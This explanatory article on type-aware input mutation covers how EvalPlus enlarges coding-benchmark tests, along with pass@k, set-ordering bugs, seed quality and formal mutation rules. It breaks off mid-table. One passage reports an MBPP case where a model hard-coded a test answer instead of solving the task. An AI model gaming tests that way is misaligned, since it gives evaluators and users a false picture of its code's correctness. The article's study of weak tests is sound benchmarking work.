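# Type-aware mutation of seed inputs for testing generated code

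## What problem do extra test inputs solve in code benchmarks?

Type-aware input mutation generates software tests by taking a few example inputs to a program and changing each value according to its data type, so that a whole number stays a whole number and a list of strings stays a list of strings. It can turn a few dozen examples into a thousand new inputs. Artificial intelligence researchers use it mainly to strengthen coding benchmarks, the collections of programming tasks used to measure how well language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) write code. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, made it part of a testing framework named EvalPlus and gave HumanEval, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, about 80 times as many tests as before, because its original tests accepted incorrect programs.

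### How a benchmark grades a program

A coding task gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest. A test pairs an input with an expected output. For a function that adds one to every number in a list, the input might be [1, 2, 3] and the expected output [2, 3, 4]. Each task also has a reference solution, a program the benchmark's makers treat as correct. OpenAI's dataset card for HumanEval lists the prompt, the reference solution and the test code as separate fields of every record.

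An older way of grading generated code was to compare its text with that of a reference solution, using similarity scores such as BLEU, which came from machine translation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that many different programs compute the same function. They also found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. They instead counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, which is also how developers usually decide whether to accept new code.

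A language model can write a different program each time it answers the same prompt, so benchmarks report a probability. The score pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests of a task. Chen and colleagues draw n programs per task (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

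The fraction is the share of all groups of k programs, chosen from the n, that contain no passing program. One minus the fraction is the share with at least one passing program, and the symbol in front of the bracket averages that share over tasks. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n.

The number c counts all programs that pass the tests, including incorrect ones, and the pass@k formula can magnify an error in c. Suppose that only one of a model's 200 programs for a task passes, and that this program is wrong. It raises the task's pass@1 from 0 to 0.5%, and its pass@100 from 0 to 50%. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) treats pass@k as a principal metric and warns that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

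Tests can wrongly accept an incorrect program if none of their inputs triggers its error, or wrongly reject a correct program if a test is faulty. Extra inputs help only with wrongful acceptances. They don't fix incorrect expected outputs, and an extra input that the task was never meant to allow can cause new wrongful rejections.

### HumanEval and MBPP as published

HumanEval has 164 Python tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to older problem collections were easy to find. They report an average of 7.7 tests per task. Liu and colleagues count 9.6, with a median of 7, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 105. Four tasks, including one that asks for the sum of two numbers, raise that average because their test code draws more than 100 random inputs and compares the program's answers with those of the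 reference solution. Without these four tasks, the average falls to 7.3 and the maximum to 26.

The other standard benchmark of the period, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), had even fewer tests per task. Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced it in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It has 974 short Python tasks, and crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote a description, a solution and three tests for each. The prompt normally shows the model all three tests, so a program can pass by repeating the answers. This happened on a task to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of the three tests used a number from the sequence, 383, and the model wrote a function meant to return true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues judged such hard-coding to be rare.

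More often the model wrote a plausible but oversimplified program that the tests could not distinguish from a correct one. MBPP's task 11 is to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. In all three tests the character occurs at most twice, and all the solutions that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model deleted every occurrence. To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests by hand for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of these on the normal tests, and 29 of the 33 stayed solved on the harder ones, so they estimated that about 12% of what they counted as solutions would fail. The sample is small, and a task stayed solved if even one sampled program passed, so the estimate misses any wrong programs on the other 29 tasks.

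MBPP's tests could also reject correct solutions. When Austin and colleagues edited part of the dataset, they found tests that compared decimal numbers for exact equality, which a correct program can fail because of rounding. Other tests compared lists even though the order of the elements did not matter. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the largest model solved 63% before the edits and 79% after. Clearer task descriptions account for some of that gain, since the editors reworded 56 tasks and changed the tests of only 30.

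### The bug in task 58

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a program that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval's task 58. The function receives two lists and should return the elements that they share, sorted and without duplicates. With its variable renamed, the program is:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    both = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    both.sort()
    return list(set(both))
```

The second line finds the shared elements and the third sorts them. The last line then converts the sorted list into a set and back into a list. A Python set has no duplicates and no defined order, so this conversion discards the sorting. It is also unnecessary, because the second line already removed the duplicates.

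The program still gives the right answers on the base tests that Liu and colleagues show, which were published with the benchmark. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. But for [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], an input from the enlarged suite, it returns [8, 1, 6].

The difference comes from how Python stores a set in memory. Python's set type, whose source code is Hettinger's *set object implementation*, uses a hash table, which is a row of numbered slots. Python computes a number from each element, called its hash, and uses it to determine the element's slot. A small set has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. The hash of a small positive integer is the integer itself, and the starting slot is the remainder after dividing the hash by the number of slots. Converting the set to a list reads the slots in numerical order.

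| Shared elements | Slot 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| 1, 5, 653 | | 1 | | | | 5 | 653 | |
| 1, 6, 8 | 8 | 1 | | | | | 6 | |

Integers from 0 to 7 each go to the slot of their own number, so they come out in order even if the code doesn't sort them. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by the table's 8 slots, so it goes to the front and comes out first. The base inputs in Liu and colleagues' example contain an 8 only in the first of the two lists, so it is never among the shared elements. The base input [4, 3, 2, 8] with [3, 2, 4] gives the correct [2, 3, 4]. Adding an 8 to the second list would have exposed the error, because the output would be [8, 2, 3, 4].

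The middle row of the table is an example from the task's prompt, and the program gets it right by luck. Dividing 653 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, but the element 5 already occupies slot 5. Hettinger's code then computes another slot from the old one and the higher binary digits of the hash. This gives 5 × 5 + 1 + 20 = 46, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. Slot 6 comes after slot 5, so the list stays sorted. 653 would have come before 5 in four of the six free slots.

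Larger inputs do not necessarily expose the fault. When a set receives its fifth element, the table grows to 32 slots, so 8 gets its own slot. The shared elements 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 therefore come out sorted, although 1, 6 and 8 alone do not. To expose the fault with small numbers, a test needs an overlap of two to four elements in which the set places a value of 8 or more before a smaller one. Nothing in the task description would lead a person writing tests by hand to that combination, and a tester who added longer lists of small numbers would also have missed it.

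*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a paper on incorrect programs written by code models, includes another wrong solution to the same task. The program intersects the two sets and returns the result without the sorting that the task description asks for, yet it answers both of the prompt's examples correctly because of the same slot arithmetic.

### Fuzzing, differential testing and the two meanings of mutation

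Software engineers have long used fuzzing to test programs on inputs that nobody would think of. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The simplest fuzzers feed the program random bytes, an approach for which Liu and colleagues cite a 1990 study of Unix utilities by Miller, Fredriksen and So. A mutation-based fuzzer starts instead from a pool of seed inputs known to be valid. It picks one, changes it slightly, runs the program on the result, and may add the new input to the pool for further changes.

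Fuzzers traditionally look for crashes, which are easy to recognise without knowing the right output. ChatGPT's program for task 58 never crashes on two lists of integers, but it returns a list in the wrong order, which a check for crashes would miss. Differential testing can catch this error because it runs two programs on the same input and treats a difference in their outputs as a sign that at least one of them has an error. In a coding benchmark, the second program is the reference solution. For task 58 it returns [1, 6, 8] where ChatGPT's program returns [8, 1, 6], so nobody has to write an expected output by hand. The method counts every difference as an error in the model's program, which is fair only if the reference solution is correct, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own solutions were not.

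The word "mutation" has two senses in software testing, and EvalPlus involves both. Type-aware input mutation changes the data that goes into a program, while mutation testing changes the program itself. In mutation testing, an engineer makes many copies of a correct program, called program mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as "<" in place of "≤". If at least one test fails on a program mutant, the tests have "killed" it, and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are. Mutation testing therefore evaluates existing tests and adds no new inputs. Liu and colleagues use it for test-suite reduction, choosing a small subset of tests that kills the same mutants as the full suite. Their paper uses "mutant" for a changed input in one part and for a faulty program in another.

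### Where the technique came from

For type-aware mutation, Liu and colleagues cite work on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) replaced operators in existing formulas with others that take the same kinds of argument and return the same kind of result, such as "equals" for "greater than". Arbitrary replacements often produce invalid formulas. If a formula asserts that one quantity is greater than another, replacing "greater than" with "times" leaves a number where a true-or-false value is required, and the solver rejects the formula before trying to solve it. Winterer and colleagues gave each new formula to two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, and looked for disagreements.

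The tool OpFuzz took no more than 212 lines of code. In the year to September 2020 it led to 1,092 bug reports, of which the solvers' developers confirmed 819. The confirmed bugs included 184 soundness bugs, the most serious kind, in which a solver can give a wrong verdict on a formula. Earlier tools had tested the same two solvers extensively and missed these bugs. These results come from changing operators inside formulas. EvalPlus instead changes values, such as the numbers in a list, but it adopts OpFuzz's principle that a replacement should have the same type as what it replaces.

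An input can have the correct types and still not be sensible. To address this, EvalPlus reuses pieces of earlier test inputs, called ingredients, a technique borrowed from an older fuzzer named LangFuzz. Holler, Herzig and Zeller described LangFuzz in *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (2012) as a way to test interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as JavaScript. A grammar can generate syntactically valid code, but many of a language's rules lie outside its grammar. In Java, for example, a program must declare a variable before using it (The Fuzzing Book, *Fuzzing with Input Fragments*). LangFuzz reused fragments of existing code, some of them from programs that had caused trouble before. It discovered 105 severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter within three months, and its total later reached more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters, according to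 The Fuzzing Book.

Austin and colleagues had measured the problem of inadequate tests on 50 tasks two years before EvalPlus, and CodeContests, a 2022 dataset of competition problems, already included tests made by mutating existing inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the case a little when they describe their work on EvalPlus as the first study of inadequate tests in coding benchmarks. EvalPlus added a largely automatic procedure for all of HumanEval and a comparison of 26 models on the old and new tests, in which almost every score fell. Researchers testing SMT solvers could use the variable types declared in each formula, but a Python function need not declare what kind of values it accepts. EvalPlus therefore takes the types from the seed inputs, so if a seed has the wrong structure, the inputs made from it do too.

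## What do language-model seed inputs contribute?

Every input that EvalPlus generates descends from a seed input, and ChatGPT writes most of the seeds.

### The prompt and the seed pool

For each task, EvalPlus sends ChatGPT the reference solution, a random sample of the existing test inputs, and an instruction to write new inputs. In the slides for a talk on EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues list versions of this instruction that ask for difficult inputs, complex inputs or corner cases, which are inputs at the edge of what a function has to handle, such as an empty list. Their example prompt is for task 58, a function that returns the shared elements of two lists. It includes three of the base inputs and asks for corner cases in the same format. The slide shows ChatGPT's own faulty program in place of the reference solution, presumably by mistake.

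Three such prompts give around 30 seeds per task. EvalPlus drops any seed that violates the reference solution's input conditions, because the task does not define a correct output for it. Mutation then generates about 1,000 new inputs from the remaining seeds.

The seed pool starts with only ChatGPT's inputs in the paper, but it also includes the original tests in the slides. With those tests in the pool, mutation might have exposed the bug in task 58 without ChatGPT's inputs. The base input [4, 3, 2, 8] with [3, 2, 4] needs only an 8 in its second list to expose it, and EvalPlus can reuse the 8 from the first list. The HumanEval+ scores therefore don't show how much ChatGPT's seeds added to the existing human-written tests.

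### Why EvalPlus combines a model with mutation

ChatGPT can directly write inputs that must follow a pattern, such as palindromes, which read the same in both directions, and dates. Small mutations easily break these patterns. A type rule treats "level" like any other string, and deleting one letter leaves a palindrome only if that letter is the v. Random generation is much worse, since a string of nine random lowercase letters is a palindrome about once in 457,000 tries. Small changes also easily break a date such as 12-31-1999. ChatGPT can also read the reference solution, which mutation ignores, and choose inputs for particular branches, the alternative paths that the code can take.

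Liu and colleagues generated most of their inputs by mutation because they considered ChatGPT too slow and too expensive to query for so many. The cost has since fallen, as a rough calculation shows. If one input uses 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), including its share of the prompt, a thousand inputs for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks would take 16.4 million tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, at 3.25 dollars per million tokens in June 2023. At that price, the inputs would cost about 53 dollars. By December 2024, a model with a higher HumanEval score cost 0.12 dollars per million tokens, which reduces the total to about 2 dollars.

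So price was a minor obstacle for a benchmark of this size even in 2023, though it mattered more for large training sets. For a million tasks, the same calculation gives $325,000 at the earlier price and $12,000 at the later one. Prices have kept falling since, and Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years. That rate does not apply to the strongest models, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models.

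*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of tests from several methods on 270 recent programming-contest problems, with an average of 41 incorrect submissions per problem. At 50 tests per problem, an EvalPlus-style method, which mutates seed inputs, detected 71% of the incorrect programs. TestChain, in which a model writes every test, detected 68%. The mutated tests also repeated each other less. The number of distinct sets of incorrect programs caught by individual tests, divided by the number of tests, was 79% for the EvalPlus-style method and 50% for TestChain. Some of TestChain's shortfall may come from its expected outputs, which the model also writes.

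### How seeds limit the mutated inputs

Suppose a function takes one whole number and has a separate branch for values above 5,000. EvalPlus changes a whole number by 1 at a time, so a thousand mutations of the seed 10 can't get past 1,010. With a seed of 5,000, a single mutation could reach the branch. Ingredients don't help, because they also come from existing inputs.

Many fuzzers gradually get closer to such branches by recording which inputs run new parts of the program and mutating those further. EvalPlus doesn't use this feedback and picks inputs from its pool at random, so it probably depends on its seeds more than those fuzzers.

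Seeds make a large difference even with feedback. Nagy, in lecture slides on fuzzing, notes that small seeds, such as an empty file, cover the code that runs early but do not easily reach deeper code. Larger seeds start deeper but take longer to run. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to build collections of seed files. In tests with AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, its seeds did much better than naive ones and about as well as expert-curated collections. They also did better than seeds from an earlier tool that simply asks a model to write seed files, which is close to what EvalPlus does. *FuzzWise* (Nguyen, 2025) adds a second model that predicts whether each proposed seed would run code that the earlier seeds miss. This triggered more runtime errors with fewer seeds.

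Weak seeds may also explain a poor result for EvalPlus in the comparison by Ma and colleagues. Random inputs detected 81% of the incorrect programs, ten percentage points more than mutated seeds. When the EvalPlus-style method could also use correct human solutions, its detection rate rose to 80%, which suggests that better seeds would have closed most of the gap. Ma and colleagues' own method, SAGA, has a model analyse both correct and incorrect human solutions before writing code that generates inputs, and it detected 91%. All these figures use 50 tests per problem, a small fraction of the number that EvalPlus normally produces.

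Newer models still leave gaps when they write tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four models. The models readily covered boundary values they could infer directly, but struggled with other boundary values and with the paths a program takes when something goes wrong. Like human testers, they concentrated on normal inputs. The gaps appeared even in simple functions, so HumanEval's short tasks do not prevent them.

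### Seeds from the model under test

ChatGPT wrote the seeds for HumanEval+ and was also one of the models that Liu and colleagues graded on it. If a model writes a program that fails to handle negative numbers, it may also leave them out of its test inputs, and then the error goes undetected. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to EvalPlus in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, arguing that a model's code might look better on inputs from the same model than on inputs from another.

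Some evidence points to such a bias in model-written tests in general. Ma and colleagues found that models' solutions to contest problems did substantially better on tests written by the same model than on the contests' official tests. They also found that errors in model-written programs resemble each other, while human errors vary widely. But the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of those tests, whereas EvalPlus takes the outputs from the reference solution.

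Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, give a reason to think that the expected outputs are the main problem. They had five models each write tests for tasks on which that model had produced a faulty program. Tests written right after the faulty program, in the same conversation, detected 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. They then ignored the expected outputs and checked only whether a test made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution. By this measure, the tests written from the description alone were often the worst. Seeing the faulty code therefore seems to have made the expected outputs less accurate but left the inputs about as good, although they did not check the outputs directly.

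The scores on HumanEval+ show no obvious favouritism towards ChatGPT either. Its pass@1 fell from 73.2% on the base tests to 63.4% on HumanEval+. Two open models that scored no higher than ChatGPT on the base tests had smaller drops, WizardCoder-CodeLlama from 73.2% to 64.6% and Phind-CodeLlama from 71.3% to 67.1%. This doesn't rule out a bias, because ChatGPT's score might have fallen further with seeds from another model.

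### Estimating error without a reference solution

Valentin and colleagues avoided the problem by using the benchmarks' own test inputs as seeds. These favour no model, but there are few of them. The purpose of the study was to estimate how often a model's programs are wrong when no reference solution exists, by differential testing of the programs against each other. Valentin and colleagues call the probability that two programs disagree on an input the model's incoherence, and prove that it is at most twice the model's error:

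$$\mathbb{P}\big(P_1(X)\neq P_2(X)\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{P}\big(P_1(X)\neq f(X)\big)$$

Here P₁ and P₂ are two programs drawn independently from the model, X is a generated input, and f is the correct function. The factor of 2 arises because either program could be the wrong one. If programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error is at least 5%. Low incoherence does not guarantee low error, because programs can agree on a wrong answer.

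Valentin and colleagues had sixteen models each write ten programs for every task in HumanEval and for 426 hand-checked tasks from MBPP. They mutated each task's seeds to produce 1,000 inputs. For each input, they compared the outputs of two programs drawn at random from the ten. They used the reference solutions only to check how well this worked.

On average, disagreements revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors, and 69% of those in MBPP. These are shares of tasks, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of incorrect programs. Ranking the sixteen models by the share of tasks without disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share without errors, with rank correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP (1 means identical order).

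Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, but this follows from the assumption that each task has exactly one correct output for every input. Two correct programs can produce different outputs if the task description doesn't specify a case or if the input is invalid.

Extra programs helped more than extra inputs. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, going from 10 programs per task to 50 raised the detection rate from 70% to 82% and the cost of querying the model from $4.45 to $22.21. Going from 100 mutated inputs to 10,000 raised the detection rate from 66% to 72% at no extra query cost. More inputs can't help when all ten programs share the same error.

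Shared errors are the method's main weakness, and some models make them much more often than others. In the table, mean error is the average share of mutated inputs on which a model's programs differ from the reference solution. The last column gives the same average for only the tasks where the study found no disagreement.

| Model, on HumanEval | Mean error | Tasks with errors that disagreement revealed | Mean error without disagreement |
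|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |

For Claude 4 Opus, agreement between programs was almost no evidence of correctness, since the error was 6.0% when programs agreed and 6.3% overall. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek-Coder R1 was nearly as accurate, yet disagreement revealed 75% of the tasks where it made errors.

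*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes three programs by Qwen3-8B that worked through a list in different ways but all mistakenly left the last element out of a count. Vague task descriptions don't necessarily produce disagreement between programs either, a risk that Richter and Papadakis (2026) call semantic collapse in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Adding programs from a second model can restore some of the missing disagreement, because different models often make different errors. For the same reason, seeds from several models would probably leave fewer gaps than seeds from ChatGPT alone.

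## How does type-aware mutation turn a few seeds into a thousand inputs?

Once EvalPlus has its 30 or so seeds, it makes all further inputs with a short loop and a rule for changing each type of value.

### The generation loop

Liu and colleagues follow the usual procedure of a mutation-based fuzzer. In outline, the loop is:

```
pool = the valid seeds
new  = 0
while new < 1000 and less than one hour has passed:
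    x = a random input from pool
    y = mutate(x)
    if y satisfies the input contract and is not in pool:
        add y to pool
        new = new + 1
```

An input contract is a condition, such as n > 0, that code can check and that every valid input for the task must satisfy. The loop also checks for duplicates because Liu and colleagues count only unique tests, though removing duplicates at the end would work just as well.

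Every accepted input joins the pool and can be mutated again, so changes build up over several steps. If the contract check came later, a single invalid input could leave dozens of invalid descendants in the pool. However, the early check also prevents the loop from passing through an invalid input to reach a valid one. For example, if a function accepts only even numbers, adding or subtracting 1 always gives an odd number, so the loop rejects every such mutation.

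Some tasks end up with far fewer than 1,000 inputs. HumanEval+ has a median of 982.5 tests per task but a mean of 764.1, and one task has only 12. Liu and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Mutating a task's seeds may produce few distinct valid inputs, or generation may reach its one-hour limit.

In their slides, Liu and colleagues sketch a slightly different loop, which mutates every input in the pool once per round. If every mutation gives a new valid input, the pool doubles each round, and 30 seeds become 960 inputs after five rounds. Each seed then has the same number of descendants, whereas random draws give some seeds many more than others.

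### The rules for each data type

The mutate function looks at the type of the value it receives and applies one of the rules for that type.

| Python type | Mutation of a value x |
|---|---|
| int, float (whole and decimal numbers) | Add 1 or subtract 1 |
| bool (true or false) | Return a random truth value |
| NoneType (the type of None, Python's "no value") | Return None |
| str (text) | Remove a substring, repeat it, or replace it with a mutation of itself |
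| list | Remove or repeat a random element, or take a mutation of the element and either insert it or put it in the element's place |
| tuple (a sequence that code cannot modify) | Convert to a list, mutate the list, convert back |
| set | Convert to a list, mutate the list, convert back |
| dict (pairs of a key and a value) | Remove a pair, replace its value with a mutation, or insert a new pair made by mutating both key and value |

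The rules for lists, dicts and strings call the mutate function again on part of the value, so a short table of rules can handle inputs of any depth. For example, given the dict {"a": [1, 2]}, the dict rule can call the function on the list [1, 2]. The list rule can then call it on the element 2, and the integer rule returns 3. The result is {"a": [1, 3]}, which is still a dict from a string to a list of integers.

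Deeply nested values change less often than shallow ones. If the four list rules are equally likely, half the mutations of a list of numbers change a number by 1, and the other half remove or repeat an element. In a list of lists of numbers, only a quarter of the mutations change a number.

The table also limits what mutation can produce. Adding or subtracting 1 doesn't change the fractional part of a decimal number, so 2.5 can become 3.5 but never 2.6. EvalPlus reads types from the seeds, so it treats a seed written as 3 as a whole number, and every input mutated from it is also whole, even if the function accepts decimals. The string rules only remove and repeat existing text. They can turn "level" into "lvel" or "levelevel", but can't add a capital letter, a digit or a space.

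The function cannot mutate an empty list, because every list rule starts from an existing element. Without one, it cannot infer what type of element the list should hold.

Some rules often have no effect. A random truth value equals the old one half the time, None always stays None, and repeating an element of a set does nothing because sets have no duplicates. A rule can also preserve the Python type but change the structure. For example, a tuple holding the two coordinates of a point can become a tuple of three numbers, and only the contract can keep it out of the pool.

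### Ingredient reuse

Suppose a function takes the name of a weekday. The string rules can turn "Monday" into "Moday" or "MonMonday", neither of which is a weekday. But if another seed contains "Friday", EvalPlus can replace "Monday" with that string to get a valid input.

Ingredients also allow some mutations that the type rules don't cover, such as adding a character that a string lacks or swapping in a decimal number with a different fractional part. If reuse extends to whole lists, it can replace an empty list with a non-empty one.

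Reuse works best on inputs with several parts, because old values can form new combinations. Thirty seeds that each contain a pair of numbers, with no number occurring twice, give 30 × 30 = 900 combinations of a first and a second number, of which 870 are new. If a function takes a single number, copying a number from another input only produces a duplicate.

The EvalPlus paper doesn't state how often fragments are reused or how large they can be. The description of a later system with a similar mechanism gives a probability of reuse and defines the system's rules exactly.

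### Mutation as a mathematical procedure

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, define type-aware mutation formally. Their system extends a benchmark in which models write programs and specifications in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Lean functions declare the types of their arguments, so VeriScale doesn't have to guess them from the seeds. It describes a mutation procedure by five components:

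| Component | Meaning | Example for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒯 | The set of input types | Includes Int, Lean's type of whole numbers |
| 𝒟 | The domain of each type, meaning all its possible values | …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … |
| 𝒪 | The mutation schemas, or rule templates, of each type | Add δ, or multiply by δ |
| p | The probability of each schema | 1/2 each |
| q | The probability of each parameter value, which can depend on the input | δ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with probability 1/5 each |

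For one type with domain D, each schema sᵢ takes a value from D and a parameter θ from a set Θᵢ and returns a value from D:

$$s_i : D \times \Theta_i \to D$$

To mutate x, VeriScale draws a schema number I from p, draws a parameter θ from q, and computes

$$M(x) = s_I(x;\theta), \qquad I \sim p,\quad \theta \sim q_I(\cdot \mid x)$$

Mutation preserves the type. Whatever schema and parameter are selected, the schema returns a member of D, so M(x) is in D. The same holds for any number of successive mutations, because each output is a permitted input for the next.

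The main work is making each schema satisfy the definition. Subtracting 2 from the natural number 1 gives −1, which is not a natural number, so VeriScale replaces negative results with 0 when it mutates natural numbers. Python has one type for positive and negative whole numbers, so EvalPlus can turn 0 into −1, and it relies on the contract to reject −1 where a task doesn't allow it.

Replacing negative results with 0 also makes the natural-number rules produce more zeros, and 0 is a boundary value that often reveals errors. For a natural number of 3 or more, three of the five multipliers (−2, −1 and 0) give 0, so a mutation returns 0 with probability 3/10. The probability is 1/10 for a positive integer of the same size whose mutations may be negative.

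The proof covers only the types of the inputs. One task Bai and colleagues use is to convert a binary number, given as a list of natural numbers, to decimal. Doubling the middle digit of [1, 1, 1] gives [1, 2, 1], which is still a list of natural numbers but no longer a binary number. EvalPlus would discard such an input, while VeriScale keeps it to test whether a model's specification rejects it.

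VeriScale's string rules empty the string, reverse it, or append a special character. Unlike the EvalPlus rules, they cannot remove or change an individual letter without ingredient reuse. But VeriScale can extend an empty list, because it knows the element type and appends a new value instead of copying an existing one.

### One step from the list [3, 1]

To mutate a list of whole numbers, VeriScale picks one of four schemas with equal probability. It changes one element by the rule for whole numbers, appends a number from −5 to 5, deletes an element, or reverses the list. It also draws positions and numbers uniformly at random.

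Consider how [3, 1] can become [3, 2] in one step, with ingredient reuse off. VeriScale must choose to change an element (1/4), choose the second position (1/2), choose either addition or multiplication (1/2), and choose the right δ (1/5). Adding 1 to the element 1 gives 2, and so does multiplying it by 2. Each route has the probability

$$\frac14\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac15=\frac1{80}$$

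and the two together give 1/40. No other schema leads to [3, 2], since appending and deleting change the length and reversing gives [1, 3].

The same calculation works for every other result. The table lists some of them.

| Result of one step from [3, 1] | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | Reversal | 1/4 |
| [3] | Deletion of the 1 | 1/8 |
| [3, 1, 4] | Appending 4 | 1/44 |
| [3, 2] | Adding 1 or multiplying by 2 | 1/40 |
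| [3, 3] | Adding 2 | 1/80 |
| [3, 1] | Adding 0 or multiplying by 1, to either element | 1/20 |

One mutation step can produce 27 different new lists, some much more likely than others. The reversed list comes up ten times as often as [3, 2], though [3, 2] may be just as useful as a test.

The last row shows that one step in 20 changes nothing. The share is much higher for shorter lists. For [0], multiplication always gives 0 and reversal has no effect, so 40% of steps return the same list. For the empty list, three of the four schemas do nothing, so 75% of steps return the same list. Steps that do change something can also undo each other, such as two reversals in a row. Counting every mutation as a new test would therefore overstate the size of the test suite, so the generator has to remove duplicates.

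### How far inputs move from their seeds

Here, an input's distance is the number of mutations between it and its seed. A seed has distance 0, and a mutated input has its parent's distance plus 1. How large do distances become as a pool grows from 30 inputs to 1,030?

Assume that each input in the pool is equally likely to be the parent of the next accepted input. If the pool has n inputs with mean distance d(n), the next input has an expected distance of d(n) + 1. The new mean is

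$$d(n+1)=\frac{n\,d(n)+d(n)+1}{n+1}=d(n)+\frac1{n+1}$$

The mean therefore rises by 1/31 with the first new input, by 1/32 with the next, and so on down to 1/1,030. Writing H(n) for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the final mean is

$$d(1030)=H(1030)-H(30)\approx 7.52-3.99\approx 3.5$$

The typical input in the pool is only three or four mutations away from a seed. Just over half are at most three mutations away, and about 3% are eight or more away.

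Generating more inputs hardly changes this, because the harmonic number grows about as slowly as a logarithm. Going from 1,000 new inputs to 10,000 would raise the mean distance from 3.5 to 5.8, and doubling it to 7 would take a pool of about 35,000. Most of the inputs the method generates are close to its seeds, and generating more mostly adds inputs in the same area.

The loop also mutates some seeds and their descendants more than others. When a seed gains descendants early, the next parent is more likely to come from its family. Under the same assumption, the average family has 34 members including its seed, but the largest of the 30 families has about 135, or 13% of the pool. There is a 58% chance that at least one seed has no descendants. If that seed is the only one near an error, the loop never explores the area around it. The version of the loop in the slides avoids this because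 it mutates every input in each round. Its inputs stay even closer to the seeds, with a mean distance of 2.5 after five rounds.

The assumption behind these figures is least accurate for functions with very few possible mutations. Suppose a function takes one whole number and has 30 seeds that lie far apart. Each seed grows into an unbroken run of numbers, and only a step outwards from either end of a run gives a new number. When the pool has N numbers, a mutation has a 30/N chance of producing a new one. The loop then needs about 17,650 attempts to produce 1,000 new inputs, which is still fast. The runs extend about 17 numbers to each side of their seeds, so a seed of 10 typically leads to tests between about −7 and 27. The new inputs are on average about 9 away from their seeds, further than in the general calculation, because only the outermost numbers have new neighbours. Even a distance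 of 17 is very small compared with the range of possible inputs.

Distance is the number of mutation steps, and a single step can change an input a lot. Removing a long substring or inserting an ingredient changes an input much more than adding 1 to a number. Multiplication in VeriScale has a similar effect, since nine doublings turn 10 into 5,120.

VeriScale's settings would not allow nine doublings, though, because each mutation has at most five steps, and five doublings take 10 only to 320. Bai and colleagues have a model write 40 candidate inputs per task and make up to 15 mutations of each, which yields at most 600 mutated inputs. Each step changes one argument of the function, and with probability 0.3 it reuses an ingredient instead of applying a type rule. A five-step mutation therefore has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of reusing at least one ingredient.

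The limit of 15 spreads effort more evenly over the seeds than random draws from a growing pool do. It also excludes the rare long chains of changes that EvalPlus can produce, though neither design searches far from its seeds.

### How an 8 gets into both lists

If the seed pool includes the base input with the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], adding an 8 to the second list exposes the bug in ChatGPT's common-elements program (task 58). Mutation can add that 8 in more than one way.

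With the type rules of EvalPlus alone, the shortest route raises the 4 in the second list to 8, one unit at a time.

| Mutations | Second list | Shared elements | Output of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [3, 2, 4] | 2, 3, 4 | [2, 3, 4], correct |
| 1 | [3, 2, 5] | 2, 3 | [2, 3], correct |
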